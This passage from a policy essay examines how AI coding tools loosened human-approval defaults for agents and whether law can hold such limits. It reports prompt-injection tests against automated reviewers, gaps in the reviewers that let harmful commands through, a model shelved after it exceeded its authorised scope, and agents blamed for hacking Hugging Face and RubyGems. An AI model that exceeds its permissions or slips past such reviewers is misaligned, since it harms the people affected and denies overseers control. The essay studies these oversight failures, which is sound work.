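Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, changed sooner. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes an earlier design in which commands ran in a sandbox without network access, and the agent needed the user's approval to leave it. Its *Auto-review Run Mode* explains that in version 3.6 another model began deciding whether to allow an action outside the sandbox, try something else or ask the user. Tech Dev Notes' *Newly documented features* (2026) records that Cursor's documentation listed this mode as the default by 23 June. The documentation also described the reviewing model and the user's list of permitted commands as best-effort guardrails rather than hard security boundaries.

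Some Cursor users who had chosen to approve every command not on their allowlist lost that setting without meaning to. A reply in a forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, explains that each approval request included an "Enable Auto-review" box that Cursor had already ticked. Anyone who overlooked the box and clicked "Run" was switched to automated review, a looser mode, from then on. In another thread, *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that a chat window should never override a setting chosen elsewhere. Two threads can't show how many people this affected.

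OpenAI has been slower to change its default. As of May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless someone chose the automated reviewer (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). By default, the agent also has no network access and can write only in the folder where it is working, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

In June 2025, Microsoft's editor VS Code, which runs GitHub's Copilot agent, asked users to approve each tool call. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) reported that users could turn on automatic approval as an experiment, with a warning that they would lose the chance to cancel destructive actions. By April 2026, GitHub (2026) had added a preview of Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is done. Techzine's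 *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default* reports that Microsoft then turned the feature on for all users. "Enabled by default" here means that everyone can choose Autopilot, but Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* still lists the starting mode as "Default approvals", which shows confirmation requests where the settings require them.

| Product | Earlier arrangement | Default in 2026 | Loosest mode on offer |
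|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before every file write and shell command | Automated review from August on Pro, Max and Team plans | Bypass permissions |
| Cursor | Work in a sandbox, ask before leaving it | Automated review by June | Run Everything |
| Codex | Work in a sandbox, ask before leaving it | Unchanged in May, with automated review as an option | Full Access |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask before each tool call | Ask where settings require it | Autopilot |

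Two of the four products therefore stopped relying on human oversight by default within a few months of each other, and all four let users turn it off entirely. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but the companies had also all seen users skip prompts. None of them has published evidence of how much a competitor's change influenced its own.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have also loosened limits on themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models. The earlier policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

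The new condition follows the reasoning of the two-firm example. A company that holds back alone gets the worst outcome in the table, unless it is so far ahead that its rival can't catch up in the meantime. But if two companies are close, each could refuse to pause because of the other, even though a pause would relieve the most pressure when the race is close. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

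That title overstated the case, because Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer and OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice, although neither had a binding duty to do so. Those pauses followed break-ins, whereas the old pledge would have applied before any harm, as soon as the company found its safeguards inadequate. The pledge also concerned the development of models rather than the permissions of customers' agents, so it is indirect evidence about autonomy caps, but it does show that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it looks expensive.

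### How much firms gain by loosening limits

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Firms may expect the profits later, or fear being the only one without agents. Either motive would push a firm to loosen its limits on agents before anyone had measured the gain.

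The measured gains depend on what researchers count. Anthropic reports a 25% gain in pull requests with automated review, but some of that work may never reach a customer. In work described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If extra pull requests led to releases in the same proportion, a 25% increase would produce only about 4% more releases. This is a rough estimate because pull requests and coding activity are different measures, but it suggests that the $1 million gain in the two-firm example may be smaller in practice than the firms believe.

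Individual customers report larger changes to how they work. Anthropic says that Nuro runs research agents overnight and has pull requests ready for review by morning, and that Adobe's agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries. Automated review helps far more when an agent runs overnight than when its user is at her desk, because a single unanswered prompt at 11 p.m. can stop work until morning. But Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product, and they have no comparison groups.

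Habit slows adoption too. Deloitte found in its 2026 survey that 84% of companies hadn't redesigned jobs to fit AI. A company that still sends every invoice to the same manager keeps a person in the process, whether or not anyone thinks of the manager as a safeguard. A reorganisation could remove that protection, since nobody would have recorded why the manager was there.

### Where companies have held back

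Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is a poor product for any business accountable for what the agent does. But the decision came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when another incident would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI. If a competitor releases a stronger agent first, it will be clearer whether such restraint lasts. Shelving the public release also leaves open how much OpenAI uses the model internally.

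OpenAI tightened Codex's permissions over the summer. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the removal of "--full-auto", a shortcut that let the agent work in its folder without approval prompts. OpenAI had never documented the shortcut, but people used it widely in automated scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. OpenAI also changed the sandbox on Linux and Windows to block access to forbidden files, some of which the agent could previously reach. Removing the shortcut makes unattended use less convenient but doesn't forbid it. Codex still has a Full Access mode that gives it unrestricted use of the disk and network, as Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns.

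Business customers have moved more slowly than individuals, partly because their suppliers let them. Anthropic left automated review off by default for its Enterprise plan, for API customers, and on the cloud platforms that resell Claude, to give administrators time to assess the change. In August it expected to change those defaults within about a month. In late October it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations. The delay shows that Anthropic was cautious, but it doesn't show that customers wanted to keep human approval. Garner Health, for one, used its central settings to turn automated review on for all 550 employees.

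Administrators can use the same kind of control to keep a limit in place. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that stops a company's employees from skipping Copilot's permission prompts. This closes the gap in the two-firm example, in which the firm bears the liability but the programmer clicks the button. A buyer could require the setting in its contracts with software suppliers, and an insurer could make it a condition of cover. The announcement doesn't give the number of companies using the setting.

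### Erosion or a better safeguard?

A cap erodes when people loosen it and nothing else stops the harmful actions it used to stop. If a new check stops at least as many of them and the agent's powers stay the same, a better safeguard has replaced the old one. OpenAI's documentation describes Codex's automated review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The review doesn't give the agent more network access or let it write to more folders, and it handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person.

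The allow-rules and bypassed sessions were erosion by this definition. The move to automated review in Claude Code looks more like replacement, and for some users it restored a limit they had given up. While automated review is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything, so the reviewer checks Python commands even for a user who had allowed all of them. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the feature because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks. Since mid-May, the reviewer has refused at least one action in about 10% of its sessions.

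Suppose 1,000 sessions each contain one dangerous command, and users bypass all checks in a quarter of them. If users catch 13.6% of the commands in the other 750 sessions, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 102, and 898 get through, including the 250 in the bypassed sessions. If automated review covers all 1,000 sessions and catches 89%, 110 get through. Agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under automated review before more got through. If users caught 60%, roughly the share in the simulated day of office actions, agents would still have to attempt five times as many. But for a programmer who never bypasses the checks and catches 95% of dangerous commands, switching to automated review more than doubles the number that get through.

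An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested how much protection automated review adds against attackers. The testers hid malicious instructions in 72 tasks and ran each task ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review. Most of that protection came from the models themselves, since only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks bypassed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded under Full Access, which has no checks, and 5.83% under automated review. The reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked but let 42 through. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, which could change the result. The tests compared automated review only with no checks, so they don't show how well a human reviewer would have done.

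Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks a strict sandbox is a better replacement for approval. Limits on files and network connections work the same way every time, and he trusts them "a whole lot more" than a model's judgment (Willison, 2026). He notes that Claude Code's automated review let the agent install a project's listed software packages by default. If an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, and the list doesn't fix which version to use, the agent may install the attacker's version without the reviewer blocking it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Codex's reviewer, which attackers misled into approving commands in tests and which never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. A reviewer gives a developer a second safeguard if the sandbox stays in place, but a developer that opens the sandbox because it has a reviewer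 is replacing a dependable limit with a less dependable one.

An automated reviewer that replaces human approval can also be weakened, and customers are much less likely to notice that than a missing approval button. Reviewing every action costs money and takes time, so a developer has a reason to use a cheaper model or loosen its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models are better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI nevertheless used GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to low, and Cursor's *Run Modes* names a small, fast Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, as its reviewer. Neither choice shows that the reviews are poor.

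Even when automated review is a better safeguard than manual approval, it removes delays that slow agents down. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 within its sandbox and asked to leave it for the other 720, all of which a person would have had to answer under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those seven cases, leaving three for the user. If each answer takes a minute, the reviewer cuts the human time needed from 12 hours to three minutes. Trębacz and colleagues want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees. They discuss that prospect under the heading "Oversight in the Far Future", and warn in a footnote that this could mean "as soon as late-2026".

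Anthropic already knows what share of Claude Code sessions begin with checks bypassed, and that figure would help show what automated review is replacing. If the share has fallen well below 25% since August, people who had abandoned their limits have accepted automated review as a new one. If it is still about 25%, automated review has mostly replaced human approval, and the users at greatest risk are still bypassing checks.

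Developers would also need to report serious harm per task and in total. If automated review halves the rate of harm per task while agents do three times as much work, total harm rises by half, even though every session is safer. Every few months, an outside group could test each product's automated reviewer on dangerous actions that its developer has never seen, and publish the share the reviewer catches along with any change to the agent's default permissions. A falling catch rate or wider permissions, without a new check to compensate, would be evidence that the limits are eroding. It would also be evidence if developers loosened their limits soon after a competitor did, but tightened them only after an accident.

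## Whether law can hold limits that markets erode

A law could remove much of the pressure that leads companies to loosen limits on their agents, because it binds their competitors too. If both bookkeeping firms in the earlier example had to keep human approval, neither could win the other's customers by dropping it. This works only if somebody notices when a firm breaks the law and can make the firm stop. Governments have already limited automated systems in share trading, driving and decisions about people, with mixed results.

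### Trading limits and Knight Capital

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, which took effect in 2011, according to a legal note on Mondaq. It applies to any broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets customers trade through it. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the broker to have controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is out of range. The broker chooses the thresholds, reviews the controls every year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule. The rule caps the authority of trading software but not its autonomy, since it doesn't require a person to approve orders.

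On 1 August 2012, with the rule in force, a faulty update at the broker Knight Capital activated an old, defective function in the software that sent its orders. The software could no longer tell when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, and that the software sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers. At that rate, about 1,500 orders a second, a supervisor who took five minutes to react would have let through more than 400,000.

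Knight had no check that compared the orders its software sent with the orders that had come in from customers. At the average rate the software sent orders, a limit of 100 for each customer order would have stopped it after about 14 seconds. Knight's limits on its total exposure didn't work because it had not connected them to the account where the shares were accumulating. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

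Anyone watching the exchange could see the runaway orders, but until that morning only Knight could have seen that its controls were inadequate. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 did not confirm that the controls complied with the rule. But the rule has brokers keep these certificates in their own records, so people outside the firm may not learn that this confirmation is missing.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost. Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days, the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports, and it later merged with a rival that had helped to rescue it. Since Knight had much more to lose from the accident than from any likely fine, a larger fine might not have changed its behaviour, though regular testing might have. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory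 body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the annual certificate.

The limit failed at Knight, but the case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. One disaster can't show how often the rule works, because when a control rejects a bad order, there is usually no accident to report.

### Driving permits and Cruise

California gives companies separate permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them for the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed Cruise to run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco, but halved that number in August 2023 after one of them hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Halving a fleet should roughly halve its accidents without making any one car safer. On 2 October, a collision involving a Cruise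 car seriously injured a pedestrian.

The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect and no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but had to meet the department's conditions to get the suspended permits back (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The suspension moved Cruise to a lower level of autonomy after a failure, much as *Soei* proposes for coding agents, except that a regulator made the decision.

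This limit held in that the driverless cars had to stop carrying the public. The DMV could act without waiting for a court, and cars on public streets are hard to hide. The department still took 22 days to act, and it depended partly on Cruise for the facts. One of its legal grounds was that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision. Cruise later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving a federal safety regulator a false record, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Company Enters Into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Losing the permits probably mattered far more than the fine, because Cruise's business was driverless cars.

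A similar scheme for agents would need its own source of evidence. When an agent causes damage, the developer or the customer usually holds the logs, and either may have a reason to leave something out.

### When a person's part is only nominal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are made "solely" by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

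In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to disclose the factors behind it or their weights, and argued that lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this argument would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

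The Court of Justice held that the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The score can still count as an automated decision when a person at the bank takes part, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so companies have to comply even if nobody invokes it.

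The ruling closed a large loophole, but it came more than five years after the woman complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. She could not have discovered the breach from her refusal, because only SCHUFA knew how it calculated the score and only the lender knew how closely it followed the score. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but this case was about whether she could see her data and have it erased. The limit held in law, but it is unclear how many lenders changed what their staff do.

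A court that applied the same reasoning to agents might disregard an approver who nearly always agrees. But the overall approval rate would be a poor test, because most of an agent's requests are harmless. The SCHUFA ruling relied on how banks responded to low scores. The equivalent for an agent is how the approver responds to bad requests, which a company can measure by planting some among the real ones.

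California's 2026 ban on dismissals decided by AI alone depends on the same distinction. If an agent picks 40 employees to dismiss and a manager confirms the list in two minutes, a person has formally made the decision after spending an average of three seconds on each employee. The ban would do little to protect those employees unless someone examined what the manager had considered.

### Rules that already reach agents

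Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This lets them intervene but doesn't require them to approve each action. Anthropic's paid testers could also refuse dangerous commands, but they mostly approved them.

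The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. The same agent could therefore be covered when it ranks applicants but not when it sends a supplier $80,000. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved them to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislatures, like companies, can therefore loosen a limit before anyone has tested it. If METR's latest doubling rate continued, the length of tasks agents can finish would grow about 22-fold during the shorter delay, of 16 months.

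Financial firms' existing duties still apply when they hand work to an AI agent. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, note that FINRA and the federal banking agencies increasingly expect firms to deal with unauthorised actions, mishandled data and poor supervision. The lawyers advise firms to treat access to a system as separate from authority to use it. They also recommend testing powerful agents regularly, including by trying to talk them into exceeding their authority, and suspending or retiring any that do. The market access rule also applies to AI agents that trade through a broker, since its limits don't depend on who or what wrote the order.

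Limits on each firm can miss a danger that several firms create together, because every firm could stay under its own limit while the danger grows. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models might take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

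Most official guidance specific to AI agents is voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict agents' tools and permissions and to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval. The joint advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is similar. Such guidance can still gain some force if a court or insurer uses it to judge whether a company was careful.

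### The Warner bill on consumer agents

Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment on 29 June 2026. The U.S. Senate record shows that he introduced it under the same title, as S. 5051, on 21 July, and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It is still pending there, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The bill's main purpose is to give agents more access. Online platforms with over 50 million American customers would have to give a user's chosen agent access on the same terms as the user. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, gives the example of an Amazon customer who could use an independent shopping agent instead of Amazon's Alexa.

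In return, the agents would have to operate within limits. The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers agents whose authority is "scope-limited" and "revocable". Their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. A provider could register by vouching for itself, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's proposed Autonomy Passport, registration would apply both to companies and to people who run an agent only for themselves.

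An agent would have to record its actions in real time and show the user those records on request. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user had specifically agreed, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first. Providers could not use a contract to escape these duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and in setting a fine it would count each affected user as a separate violation. At $100 per violation, a fault affecting 200,000 users would lead to a $20 million fine.

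Several gaps could weaken these limits. The rule on passing authority seems to cover only agents that another company operates, so a provider might still start hundreds of its own sub-agents. Users can also tell an agent to delete its records, so a third party harmed by the agent could be left without evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine identifies what may be the largest gap, which is that the bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate interface and doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to be the user. A provider could build its agent that way to avoid registration.

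In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology is ready. She argues that nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent acted, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to one of them. But Warner's draft requires records only of what the agent did, which software can produce by logging tool calls. A log of purchases would not, however, show whether an agent had favoured a seller for improper reasons. Goodman also questions whether the FTC would enforce the law independently, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. She still thinks an early law could be useful if the government used it to push developers towards better auditing.

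The bill would pace AI by restricting what each consumer agent may do, but it could also speed up the use of agents by forcing large platforms to admit them. The draft sets no maximum number of actions and no general requirement for human approval, though the FTC could narrow an agent's permitted scope in sensitive areas such as finance.

Its prospects are uncertain. In September, Warner said that a set of safety protocols was the only thing Congress could realistically pass in the short term, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, and even that faces Republican reluctance. A bipartisan House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them, and cutting off their access. Representative Josh Gottheimer called it "a driver's license on every AI agent". But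 a driver's licence is a legal requirement, and the bill as described in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* would produce standards and best practices instead.

### What carries over from trading and driving

The older rules had advantages that a general law on agents would lack.

| | Who needs permission to operate | How the problem came to light | Time until an official response |
|---|---|---|---|
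| Knight Capital | Registered brokers | Millions of orders on public exchanges | 14 months to the penalty |
| Cruise | Holders of state permits | An injury on a city street | 22 days to the suspension |
| SCHUFA | No permit under Article 22 | A rejected applicant complained | 5 years from complaint to EU ruling |
| A general-purpose agent | Usually nobody | A victim notices, or a company discloses it | No set procedure |

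A regulator of self-driving cars knows which companies have cars on the road and can judge them all on one task. But a business can set up an AI agent in an afternoon, on its own computer or a rented one abroad, and give it a different job the next day, so issuing a permit for each use would be unworkable. Permits might be manageable for a few narrow uses in which a licensed organisation is already responsible, such as prescribing drugs or operating a power grid.

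The market access rule offers a better model because it regulates the brokers that every order has to pass through, so the SEC doesn't have to find every trading program. Banks could similarly refuse an agent's transfer above a set amount until a person confirms it. A bank would have to know that the customer was using an agent, perhaps by issuing agents their own credentials, or else apply the rule to every payment. Cloud companies could also require a person to confirm the deletion of any large database.

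The rule also puts the financial controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch them off. Programmers, by contrast, could switch off controls on their agents by clicking "don't ask again". A law that moved such controls from the user's settings to the bank or cloud provider would address much of the erosion seen in programming tools, and it would pass the enforceability tests discussed earlier.

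Many harmful actions have no such entry point. An agent can write a misleading report or help to design a weapon without going through a bank or broker. A stolen credential may also look the same as a legitimate one. Even where an entry point exists, the firm responsible for it may not have connected its controls, as Knight's failure shows.

### Liability as an alternative

Lawmakers could make companies pay for the harm their agents do, and let the companies choose their own precautions, instead of specifying a cap. Lawmakers then wouldn't have to define an "action" or an autonomy level, and the law wouldn't go out of date when models improve.

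Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill of this kind on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act would extend federal computer crime law to a company that knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. After the incidents of 2026, a leading developer could hardly claim it had no reason to know. Courts would still have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and their rulings might eventually amount to a cap. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that used a valid password to pay the wrong supplier.

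Companies can also use contracts to shift the cost. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term may determine which of the two companies ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind a victim who never signed it. It also moves the incentive to prevent mistakes to the customer, who can restrict the agent's permissions but cannot retrain the model.

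For the two bookkeeping firms, keeping the cap paid only if the expected liability, *L*, was above $1 million a year. That liability depends on more than the harm. If *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *q* the chance that the victim can trace it to the firm and prove the case, *D* the damage and *A* the most the firm can pay, then

*L* = *p* × *q* × min(*D*, *A*)

The earlier figure of $1.5 million, from a 5% chance of paying $30 million, assumed that victims could always prove their case and that the firm could pay in full. If victims can prove only half of such cases, *L* falls to $750,000 and the firm relaxes its cap. The same happens if every victim wins but the firm has only $15 million. Records of agents' actions would help victims prove their cases, and compulsory insurance would help cover damages the firm can't pay.

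Agents are hard to trace. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai", a clue that a careful attacker would not leave. OpenAI said it was investigating.

Even certain, unlimited liability, which can lead a company to guard against dangers it knows about, may leave it exposed to others. Knight bore its own losses and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), so it had every financial reason to install a working limit. It hadn't realised that the limit it had didn't work. Required tests can find some of the dangers a company has missed. If a harm would be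 too great for any company to pay for, only a limit that applies beforehand is of much use.

### One country acting alone

Representative Mike Lawler co-sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act but opposes a pause. He argues that if the United States "taps the brakes while others floor it", the result will be "someone else's AI". Warner instead sees the same rivalry as a reason for the US to work with China, France, the United Arab Emirates and others.

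The objection is weaker against limits on access to a service than against limits on developers, because a single country can control much of what agents do inside its own institutions. If American banks had to confirm large payments by agents, a Chinese company's agent would meet the same check as an American one when it used an American account, so the Chinese company would gain no advantage in that market. The Warner bill would require any agent to register before using the interface of a large American platform, wherever the agent's provider was based.

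The law has much less power over agents that act elsewhere or break in from abroad. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company that came forward. If they had belonged to an unknown group in an uncooperative country, neither deregistration nor a lawsuit would have stopped them.

A national law would also have trouble limiting the agents that developers use for their own AI research, where a cap might do the most to slow progress. That work runs on the developer's own computers, so no bank, broker or shopping platform can block it. A government could send inspectors, but a country that imposed a cap alone would delay its own developers while its rivals continued.
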